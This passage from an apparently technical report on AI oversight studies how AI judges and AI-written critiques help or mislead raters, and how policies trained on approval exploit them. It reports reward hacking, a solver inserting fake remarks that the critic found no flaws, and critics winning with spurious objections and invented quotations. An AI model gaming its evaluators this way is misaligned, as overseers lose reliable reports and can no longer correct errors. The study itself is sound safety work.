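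Yang and colleagues interpret the divergence as reward hacking. They argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift its whole curve by a constant and so could not make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rises. To test this argument, write the gold score as the true quality of the answers plus the gold judge's average bias. Between any two checkpoints,

change in gold score = change in quality + change in average bias

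If the average bias stays the same, the last term is zero and a falling gold score means falling quality. But the average bias can change even when the judge follows the same rule. Suppose the gold judge always deducts 10 points from answers that follow a rigid template, whatever their content, and training raises the share of such answers from 10% to 90%. The average deduction grows from 1 point to 9, so the average gold score falls by 8 points with no change in quality. If the training judge gives templated answers higher scores, its average score rises at the same time, and the two curves diverge just as they would under reward hacking. If the gold judge also gave templated answers higher scores, it could hide a real decline in quality.

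The example is close to what happened in the experiment. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a scientific question hit the length limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out that the gold judge's errors change with the policy, and they cite the changes in the answers, together with a breakdown by criterion, as further evidence of hacking. The breakdown uses the same judge's verdicts, so it can't reveal that judge's errors. The answers are better evidence, since placeholder lists are poor answers by any standard. Quality probably did fall, but nobody can say how much of the 3-point medical decline reflects lower quality rather than the judge's preferences.

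The experimenter could also rewrite answers from the peak in the style of answers from the end of training, keeping their content the same, and see whether the gold score changes. Experts could grade answers from both points without knowing which were which.

In practice, judge errors vary with the model being judged. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, had five strong models answer 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Two AI judges, GPT-5 mini and the older Omni-Judge, compared each answer with a reference answer. The choice of judge hardly affected the overall scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but it changed other models' scores considerably. Omni-Judge rated one model's accuracy 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest.

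Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. The problem or the reference answer was flawed in 14 cases. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the others, mostly because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs but omitted others, such as (9, 2). GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini marked that solution wrong because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct.

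### Errors that the gold label and the evaluator share

The mathematicians looked only at disagreements, so they could not find answers that both judges got wrong. Such shared errors also make the correction formula invalid, because it assumes that errors in the gold labels are unrelated to the evaluator's errors. They can shift the measured rate in the opposite direction from the artefact described above.

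In a hypothetical experiment, the evaluator accepts 30 of 100 wrong outputs from a weak policy, and the gold judge mistakenly marks 20 of those 30 correct. That leaves 80 outputs marked wrong, of which the evaluator accepted 10, so the measured rate is 12.5% when the true rate is 30%. With a stronger policy, the evaluator accepts 60 of 100 wrong outputs, and the gold judge marks 55 of those correct. The evaluator has now accepted 5 of the 45 outputs marked wrong, so the measured rate falls slightly to 11% even though the true rate has doubled to 60%.

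Shared mistakes about correct outputs also lower the measured rate. If the evaluator and the gold judge both reject a correct proof because it is unconventional, the experiment records the rejection as correct.

Two AI judges trained on similar data may both rate the same false argument as plausible. The same confident prose can impress both human experts and raters, and a rater's own tests may cover the same simple cases as the hidden tests. Using a gold judge from another company, as Yang and colleagues did, probably reduces these shared errors but does not guarantee independence. It is safer to use a different kind of label, such as the result of running the program when the evaluator only reads it.

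### Auditing the labels

Rechecking matters most for outputs that the gold label marks wrong and the evaluator accepted, because each one raises the measured rate. The experimenter should recheck a random sample of these outputs at every policy strength. Auditing only the strongest policy, or only surprising results, would correct the measured rate for some policies but not others.

Each sample should also include some outputs that both the gold label and the evaluator rejected, and some that both approved. The experimenter shuffles the whole sample and gives it to at least two labelers with enough time and expertise. The labelers should not know which policy wrote an output, what its gold label is, or what the evaluator and the other labelers decided. After recording a first verdict, they can look at the failed test or the reference answer and revise it. Similarly, when OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench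 Pro, five engineers judged each flagged task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis.

Let M be the measured false acceptance rate. The audit finds that a share v of the accepted outputs marked wrong are truly wrong, and a share r of the rejected ones. The corrected rate is

F = M × v / (M × v + (1 − M) × r)

In the running example, v is 94% for the policy that is 40% correct but only 37% for the one that is 95% correct. The experimenter would notice the artefact from that drop, even before making any correction. For the stronger policy r is 92%, and the formula gives a corrected rate of 30%. With 100 audited outputs, the uncertainty in v alone puts that rate between about 24% and 35%. This is considerably better than a correction that falls from 40% to 15% when the assumed label error rate rises from 2% to 4%.

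The formula still leaves out wrong outputs that were given a gold label of "correct". Under the 95% policy, about 830 of every 1,000 outputs are labeled correct and accepted by the evaluator. If 2% of these were wrong, that would add about 17 accepted errors, more than the 15 identified by the gold labels. A sample of 100 of these outputs would contain only about two errors, so this part of the audit needs a larger sample or an independent automatic check to find suspicious cases. The experimenter can then weight each group by its size and recalculate the rate over all wrong outputs.

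When the audit reveals a faulty question, the experimenter should regrade or drop it for every policy. Fixing only the output that exposed the fault would favor whichever policy happened to be in the sample.

### When too few wrong outputs remain

A benchmark that strong policies have nearly solved yields few wrong answers to audit. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which has 41 private problems. That leaves about five wrong answers, so changing the verdict on one of them changes the false acceptance rate by about 20 percentage points.

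A larger benchmark doesn't solve the problem by itself, because false errors increase along with real ones. On 4,000 questions, a policy that is 99% correct makes 40 errors, while gold labels that wrongly mark 3% of correct outputs as errors add about 119 false ones. Sampling more answers to the same questions produces more wrong outputs, but they come from the same few questions and often repeat the same mistake.

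The study therefore needs questions that even the strongest policy often gets wrong. If experimenters find them by running that policy in a pilot and keeping the questions it failed according to the gold labels, they will also collect questions with faulty labels. OpenAI selected its 138 SWE-bench Verified problems in much the same way, and more than half were faulty. Experimenters have to either check the labels of questions chosen this way before using them, or choose questions by a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the gold label, such as how long experts need to solve them.

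## Comparing raters with and without AI critiques

Once the outputs have reliable gold labels, an experimenter can measure how much AI-written critiques reduce false acceptance. The fairest test is a randomized trial in which the two arms differ only in whether raters see the critiques.

### Setting up the trial

Recruiting separately for each arm can seem natural when the arms use different interfaces and instructions, but the people who sign up for one arm may be better at the task than those who sign up for another. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people answering questions alone with people who had one of two kinds of AI help. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on Prolific, a recruitment site for paid studies. Because they ran the arms as separate studies and their records do not show whether they assigned people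 at random, they call their comparisons observational.

Data handling can also create a difference between arms, even after random assignment. Shi and colleagues found and fixed two such errors. They scored each arm by its most common answer to each question. On one dataset, leftover data from an earlier study gave the unassisted arm about seven answers per question, while the assisted arms had about three. If individual raters are right 65% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 72% of the time and a majority of seven 80%, so the arm with more answers looks better even when its raters are equally skilled. On another dataset, the software failed to read 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those from one assisted arm, whose interface restricted what people could type. This difference accounted for most of the assisted arm's apparent advantage. Before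 comparing arms, an experimenter should check that each has the same number of usable verdicts per output.

Both arms also need the same total time per output, including time spent reading the critiques. If assisted raters get extra minutes, they may catch more errors because they spend longer on each output. Paying per output would reward raters who adopt the critic's opinion without checking it. An hourly rate with a bonus for correct verdicts gives both arms the same reason to be careful.

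The experimenter can assign each rater to one condition, or have every rater judge some outputs alone and others with critiques. Some raters are much more lenient than others, and having every rater work in both conditions cancels out those differences, so the trial needs fewer people. But a rater who has been reading critiques may start to look for the same kinds of mistakes when working alone, which would make the critiques seem less useful than they are. A good compromise is to give each rater one block of outputs with critiques and one without, in random order. The experimenter can then check the result using only the first blocks, which raters judged before seeing the other condition.

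Having raters judge an output alone and then again with AI help is much less informative. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos this way. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw the AI's scores and comments and could revise their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but no group scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. With reference scores based only on the experts' first scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

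The experimenter should register the main outcome, the analysis and the rules for excluding raters before the trial starts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confirmation Bias*, and their results show why it matters. They randomly assigned 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to two groups and asked them all to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer.

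The trial ran in two waves. In the first, the assisted group answered 72% correctly and the control group 74%, a significant difference (p = 0.027). In the second, the assisted group answered 75% correctly and the control group 74%. The registered analysis combined the waves and found no significant difference (p = 0.19). Without the registration, someone could have reported the first wave alone and concluded that the assistance lowered accuracy.

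A trial of critiques should report the assistance gain at each policy strength as its main outcome, together with the false rejection rate. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, so three quarters of the accuracy score came from questions with no error to catch.

### Choosing the critic

The result of the trial depends on whether the critic also changes as the policy gets stronger. Suppose an experimenter has policies and critics in three sizes and measures false acceptance for every combination:

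| | Small policy | Medium policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Small critic | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Medium critic | 26% | 36% | 50% |
| Large critic | 23% | 31% | 41% |

With a fixed critic, the results come from a single row. The small critic's assistance gain shrinks from 10 points to 3 as the policy grows, and the experimenter can attribute the drop to the policy because nothing else changes. A developer who plans to keep using an existing critic needs to know about this drop.

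A developer who upgrades the critic along with the policy would see only the diagonal, where false acceptance rises from 30% to 36% and then 41%. The assistance gain grows from 10 points to 19, but not enough to offset the rise in false acceptance among raters without critiques. To separate the policy's effect from the critic's, the experimenter needs at least some of the other cells.

A policy can also critique its own outputs, which may give different results from using a separate critic of the same size. If a model has learned something false and uses it in an answer, its critique will probably miss the error. But it may identify a shortcut it took more easily than another model would. Self-critique tests whether a model will point out the flaws it can detect in its own work. Training the policy on approval could change whether it does so, as the next section discusses.

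Saunders and colleagues filled in a grid of this kind, but they measured how often people found a critique helpful. Their claim that critiques keep pace with stronger models is based on those ratings. In a separate experiment, critiques helped people find flaws, but the best model wrote all of them. They did not measure whether people using those critiques missed more flaws as the summarizer got stronger.

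They also found that a model can sometimes detect that a summary is flawed without being able to explain the flaw. They had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary and people judged how serious the described flaw was. Choosing by the model's estimates produced better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink with larger models. Critiques worked better for addition problems and a reading comprehension test. Since a critique may leave out part of what the critic can detect, the experimenter should record the critic's estimated probability of a flaw along with the critique.

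OpenAI later trained a dedicated critic for code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques that people rate highly. The researchers tested critics of several sizes on the same set of programs, which corresponds to reading down a column of the table, and found that larger critics missed fewer bugs. A rough extrapolation suggested that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match the trained critic. These results are for critics working without people, and they do not show how well the critics would catch a stronger policy's errors.

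The contractors who inserted the bugs recorded an explanation of each. McAleese and colleagues also asked them to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs more subtle, but selecting errors this way puts the critic used for the check at a disadvantage. An experimenter who wants to compare several critics should not use any of them to select the errors.

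### Ruling out simpler explanations

If raters with critiques accept fewer errors than raters without them, the critiques were useful in practice. But the raters may have added nothing beyond the critiques, or any text on the screen might have made them more careful. A few more comparisons can test these possibilities.

The experimenter can have the critic accept or reject each output without a rater. Any critic that estimates the probability of a flaw can do this by rejecting each output whose estimate is above a cutoff. The cutoff should make the critic reject the same share of correct outputs as the assisted raters do, so that the two false acceptance rates are comparable. If the critic's false acceptance rate is lower, the raters are overruling some of its correct rejections.

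In experiments by McAleese and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people helped mainly by removing false alarms.

An AI critic can also be more accurate than human raters overall but less accurate on hard outputs, where people are most needed. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact checker at Google DeepMind and tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. It was right 87.7% of the time, while individual Prolific raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. This figure is probably slightly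 optimistic because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences.

When a study reports only accuracy, deferring to the policy can look like successful oversight, even if the rater defers on only some questions. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 65%, while the policy is right 75% of the time. If the rater answers the questions they know and copies the policy on the others, their accuracy is 82.5%, better than either could achieve alone. Yet the rater has not evaluated any of the policy's reasoning and accepts 70% of its wrong answers. If a stronger policy gets 90% of a harder set of questions right and the rater knows only 5% of the answers, the same strategy gives an accuracy of 90.5%, but the rater accepts 95% of the policy's wrong answers.

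Recchia and colleagues think this strategy contributed to a well-known positive result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who could chat with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations about MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. One might expect the opposite if questioning the model had helped them find its errors. However, people may also have asked more about harder questions, which alone could produce the pattern. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the reading comprehension questions, where participants did not have time to read the whole story and so were less likely to know the answer already.

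Experimenters can test for deference by asking people similar to the raters to answer the questions without seeing any model outputs. If critiques reduce false acceptance only on questions that most of these people can answer, critiques may not help much once models work on problems beyond the raters' knowledge.

Critiques make raters slow down, look at particular lines and suspect that something is wrong. To separate these effects from the effect of what the critiques say, experimenters can show a third group of raters placebo comments of the same length and format. These comments are accurate but don't criticize the output. For example, they might describe what each highlighted line does. A critique written for a different output would be a worse placebo, because raters would quickly see that it was irrelevant.

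The comparison with unassisted raters should still be the main result, since developers will choose between using critiques and not using them. The placebo helps explain that result. Reading takes time away from checking, so raters with the placebo might do worse than raters with nothing. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants may have followed the research questions mechanically instead of thinking about the answer. A placebo group could have shown whether the extra reading alone had this effect. Similarly, when Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI arguments, with about twice as much text in total as the next longest form of help, accuracy did not improve. They suggest that some raters may have ignored the text.

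AI critics make mistakes, so the experimenter should include some deliberately wrong critiques to see how raters respond. On a correct output, the critique can describe a flaw that does not exist, which tests whether raters start to reject good work. On a wrong output, which is the only kind where a critique can affect false acceptance, it can raise a trivial complaint and omit the real error, or say that everything is fine.

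Dong and colleagues included a test like this. They replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points higher or lower, and kept 26 of these planted errors for analysis. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been changed. The experts disagreed with the planted scores in 44% of cases and with accurate scores in 10%. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. They were somewhat better at catching excessive praise (51%) than excessive criticism (40%), though only nine of the errors were excessive praise.

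The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing an altered AI score, which is encouraging. But they had already scored the videos alone, and raters who have committed to an opinion may be harder to mislead than raters who see the critique first. Dong and colleagues had also altered 34 of the 120 scores, enough for the experts to notice that the AI was unreliable. In a trial of critiques, it would be better to include only a few wrong ones, so that they don't change how raters treat the rest, and to analyze them separately.

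### What the evidence shows so far

The studies that compare people with and without AI help measure quite different things:

| Study | Help | Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Eight critiques of a summary | Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quoted evidence | Correct verdicts where the AI was unsure | 69.3% | 73.3% |
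| Recchia and colleagues | Research questions | Correct answers | 74% | 73% |
| Shi and colleagues | Three possible answers | Correct answers where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks with suggested answers | Correct answers where the model was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

None of these studies compared policies optimized to different degrees for the raters' approval. They can show whether people use AI help well, but not whether the help keeps pace with a policy that is getting better at hiding errors.

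The oldest study, by Saunders and colleagues, has the most favorable result. They had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, then asked other people to find as many problems as they could. Different people reviewed each summary with and without AI critiques, and nobody worked on the same text twice. The 18-point difference between the two conditions has a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be chance. The people who had written the flawed summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted readers, so the assisted readers were not just making more criticisms.

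But the raters had no time limit, the texts took at most about ten minutes to work through, and the task was to list flaws. A rater deciding whether to accept an output might see a valid criticism and still consider it too minor to matter. Saunders and colleagues also had no set of summaries known to be flawless, so they could not measure how often the critiques led people to reject good work.

The study of CriticGPT used a more realistic task. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. Assisted reviewers started from the AI's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and OpenAI reported that a second reviewer preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. That is fairly modest, since 50% would mean no difference. The preference also measures only the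 quality of the reviews, and someone who writes a better review may not be better at deciding whether to accept the program.

The results are weaker when people have to decide whether an answer is right. Participants in the trial by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one leaned toward its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct." Participants moved equally far toward GPT-4's wrong answers with or without the research questions, but those who had the questions moved less toward its correct ones. For evaluators who accept or reject outputs, this would mean no protection against errors and slightly less trust in correct answers.

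The quality of the help probably explains part of this. Experts thought only 39% of the research questions about GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the questions, so the study is closer to a test of self-critique than of a separate, stronger critic. Recchia and colleagues say their results tell us little about more elaborate forms of help.

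Raters' accuracy also depends on what the AI shows them. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI fact checker's output. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Showing this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

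The benefit of showing raters evidence alone is uncertain. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, the same evidence gave no significant benefit, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A trial that uses only new raters may therefore overestimate how much critiques would help an experienced team. The study also divides the results by whether the AI fact checker was right, not by whether the sentence was true. Some of the fact checker's errors were presumably false alarms about accurate sentences, so the figures do not give the false acceptance rate.

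Shi and colleagues found the largest harm from AI assistance. Their study covered 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including questions about deceptive AI behavior, unsafe plans and disputed facts. In one assisted arm, raters saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, the AI broke the question into parts and suggested answers to many of them. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on questions the model got right and much worse on questions it got wrong. On two of the datasets, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

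These figures are not false acceptance rates either, since the raters answered questions instead of judging a policy's outputs. The closest equivalent is a dataset in which people decided whether plans for a household robot or similar agent were safe. The majority verdict of unassisted raters approved 10.3% of the unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% and 15.1% with help. But the unassisted arm had only 11 people, so one or two lenient raters could have made a noticeable difference. The labels for which questions the model got right or wrong also came from separate test runs, and on two datasets the model could search the web in those runs but not when helping raters. The advice people saw therefore sometimes differed from the answer used to classify the question.

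The help in this study consisted of answers, whereas a critique contains a specific claim about a flaw, which a rater can check. Critiques may therefore cause less harm. But a critique that lists no serious flaws could have much the same effect as an AI verdict of "correct", and a rater who trusts it may stop looking for the error.

A simple calculation shows how this could turn useful help into harmful help. Suppose that unassisted raters accept 40% of wrong outputs. When a critique identifies the real error, they accept only 15%, but when it misses the error, they feel reassured and accept 60%. If h is the share of wrong outputs on which the critique finds the error, then

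F_A = 15% × h + 60% × (1 − h)

When h is 60%, F_A is 33%, so the critiques help by 7 points. If a stronger policy's errors are harder for the critic to find and h drops to 40%, F_A rises to 42%, which is worse than the 40% without critiques. The critiques help only when h is above about 44%. An experiment that reports only the average would show that the critiques had stopped helping, but not why. Someone who knows the real error should therefore check whether each critique identifies it, as McAleese and colleagues did for inserted bugs. The trial can then report false acceptance separately for errors the critic found and errors it missed.

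## Training the policy against the assisted evaluator

In the calculation above, critiques stop helping once they find the real error in fewer than about 44% of wrong outputs. Training the policy can push a critic below that level even if the critic stays the same. When the reward is the verdict of a rater who reads critiques, training favors any wrong output the rater accepts. These include outputs with errors that the critic misses and outputs with errors that the rater would have caught alone but overlooks because of a reassuring critique.

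Suppose a policy's wrong outputs fall into four groups:

| Share of wrong outputs | Rater alone | Rater with critique |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Rejects | Rejects |
| 25% | Accepts | Rejects |
| 5% | Rejects | Accepts |
| 20% | Accepts | Accepts |

Critiques reduce false acceptance from 45% to 25%, so they would look successful in a trial on existing outputs. The trial's result would barely reflect the third group, which matters most once the critic is part of the reward.

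### The cross-over design

The experimenter trains two copies of the policy, one against the unassisted evaluator and one against the assisted evaluator. Raters then judge the outputs of both copies with and without critiques. If training makes each accepted group ten times as likely relative to the rejected ones, as in the earlier selection example, the false acceptance rates are:

| Policy | Judged without critiques | Judged with critiques |
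|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 25% |
| Trained against the unassisted evaluator | 89% | 41% |
| Trained against the assisted evaluator | 69% | 77% |

Training on approval with no assistance gives a rate of 89%. The rate is 41% when a developer uses the critic only to check the finished policy, and 77% when the developer puts the same critic into the reward. For the policy trained with the critic, the rate would have been 69% if raters had judged its errors without help. This is lower than 77%, so the critiques are now making raters worse.

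The policy trained with critiques has learned to exploit the assistance if critiques help much less with it than with the policy trained without them. Here critiques lower false acceptance by 48 points for the policy trained without them but raise it by 8 points for the policy trained with them, which means they are helping to hide errors. If the third group did not exist and its 5% were obvious errors instead, false acceptance for the policy trained with critiques would be 80% when evaluators don't see critiques and 71% when they do. The gain would still be much smaller than 48 points, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the critic misses, but critiques would do no harm.

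None of these cells shows which policy is better, so the experimenter also needs each policy's gold accuracy, the share of its outputs that the gold label marks correct. Assistance during training is supposed to raise this accuracy. Both policies need the same starting model, prompts and amount of optimization. If a reward model replaces the raters during training, the one used for the assisted policy must also take the critiques as input, or it can't reproduce their effect.

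### How closely judges follow a critic

The more a judge relies on the critic, the more training a policy against the pair becomes training against the critic alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides some evidence on how much AI judges rely on a critic, without training any policy. One model wrote an answer and then, as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model from the same developer judged the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how the judge's verdicts changed when it saw the critic's opening statement as well as the answer, rather than the answer alone. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

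| Policy and critic / judge | Task | False acceptance | Acceptance of correct answers | Macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | −35.0 | +1.8 | +18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | −20.5 | +12.3 | +17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +8.5 | +33.3 | +14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +4.5 | +0.9 | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
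| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.6 | +3.4 | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) |

All changes are in points. The Opus judge improved mainly because it rejected fewer correct answers. It also accepted about four more wrong ones, out of fewer than 50.

The paper's main comparison is between a full debate with rebuttals and a policy that defends its own answer unopposed. For the first three pairs, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points and cut false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 points. It made no significant difference to macro-F1 for the other two. A simpler judge prompt reduced the first pair's macro-F1 gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement.

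The three pairs that benefited had a critic whose own verdicts were more accurate than the unassisted judge's. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally accurate. When the researchers gave the first pair's transcripts to a judge as large as the critic, the gain from debate dropped from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The two judges were about equally accurate with the debate, but the larger one was much more accurate than the smaller one without it. So the benefit depends on how much more accurate the critic is than the judge. Because the policy stayed the same, this test can't show how the benefit changes as policies get stronger.

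In the follow-up *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall on the programming problems was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the difference arises because critics are more often wrong on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time. A policy trained against such a judge would mostly need to get past the critic, which here is the same model as the policy and may miss the same errors.

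### Frozen and co-trained critics

A frozen critic keeps the same parameters while the policy trains. This makes the results easy to interpret, but the policy can keep searching for errors that the critic misses. A co-trained critic trains alongside the policy, usually with a reward for getting the judge to reject the policy's output. It may learn to find the policy's new errors or to persuade the judge to reject correct work. An experiment with a co-trained critic therefore has to track false rejections closely. Its cross-over comparison also needs critiques from both the starting and final critics, to separate the policy's effect from the critic's.

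Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-*n* sampling in 2026 to vary the optimization pressure on the policy and the critic separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge estimated the probability that a solution was right after reading a critique. The researchers could then calculate the effect of having the policy pick the highest-rated of up to 20 solutions and the critic pick the most damaging of up to 10 critiques. On programming problems, when the judge saw no critique, selecting for its approval lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Adding an unselected critique reversed the decline, and selecting the critiques as well made no detectable difference.

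That looks encouraging for frozen critics, but the experiment used only 28 questions across three kinds of task, and the method was too noisy to detect small effects. Selection also gave the policy little opportunity to learn how to evade the critic. Generating all the solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues, reports the most complete test of a co-trained critic. Earlier work, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained models to argue for assigned answers, half of them wrong, and measured the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues instead let the policy give its own answer and measured whether training made that answer more accurate.

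One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the policy, played two roles in training. As solver, it wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem. As critic, it read the solution and argued against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and gave eight verdicts on whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic received the rest, so if six of eight verdicts favored the solver, the rewards were 0.75 and 0.25. The policy could reason privately before writing in either role, but the judge saw only the solution and the critique. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

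One comparison group trained the solver against the same judge with no critic. Another rewarded the solver for matching the reference answers, to show roughly how good it could become. The other runs used reference answers only for measurement.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
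| Reference answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the reference answers. Accuracy that lasts as training continues is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the gold labels perfectly and 0 when they are no better than chance. MCC fell steadily in training without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The coefficient combines false acceptance and false rejection, and it can change with the share of correct answers even if the judge's error rates stay the same. That effect is probably small here, so the decline mostly reflects worse judging. For example, if a judge accepts 90%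 of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, MCC is 0.61 when half the answers are correct and 0.60 when three quarters are.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or the absent critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such remarks. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question asks how many orders are possible for the remaining letters. The solver answered 128, which wrongly assumes that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. It added that "Bob", its name for the critic, could find no flaws and that the judge would find the count easy to follow. The judge accepted the answer.

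The critic mostly learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, though it also raised minor objections to the wording of problems. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received no reward for confirming them.

The design leaves some doubt about how much the critic helped. For stability, debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had been trained less at any given step. A baseline with the same learning rate and number of solver updates would show how much of the protection comes from slower training. The experiment included three runs with the judge alone, four with the critic (under different word limits and prompts) and one with reference answers. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak,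 but notes that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent.

Kenton and colleagues also evaluated each policy under the protocol it had trained with, which covers only two of the four cells in the cross-over design. The other two could be filled without further training, by having a critic review solutions from the policy trained without one and having the judge read the debate-trained policy's solutions without a critic.

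### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default outcome of debate training. They prevented it with limits of 50 to 150 words, which left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake.

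Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a debate-training project from about the same time, in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The policy in that project, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions to them. They suspect this is why the project's developers cut the model's reasoning short to make the task harder. The two results are similar in that both critics exploited the judge, until a word limit restrained one of them.

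A weaker judge made the problem more visible. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped, and the policy trained with the weakened judge was then almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no reply.

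In the preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic and sometimes did worse. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's result. One explanation is that reinforcement learning can teach a policy to make new errors that a frozen critic misses, while best-of-*n* only chooses among errors the policy already makes. Neither group tested this, and the frozen critics were different models from the co-trained one. A direct test would be to train against two copies of the same critic, one frozen and one learning.

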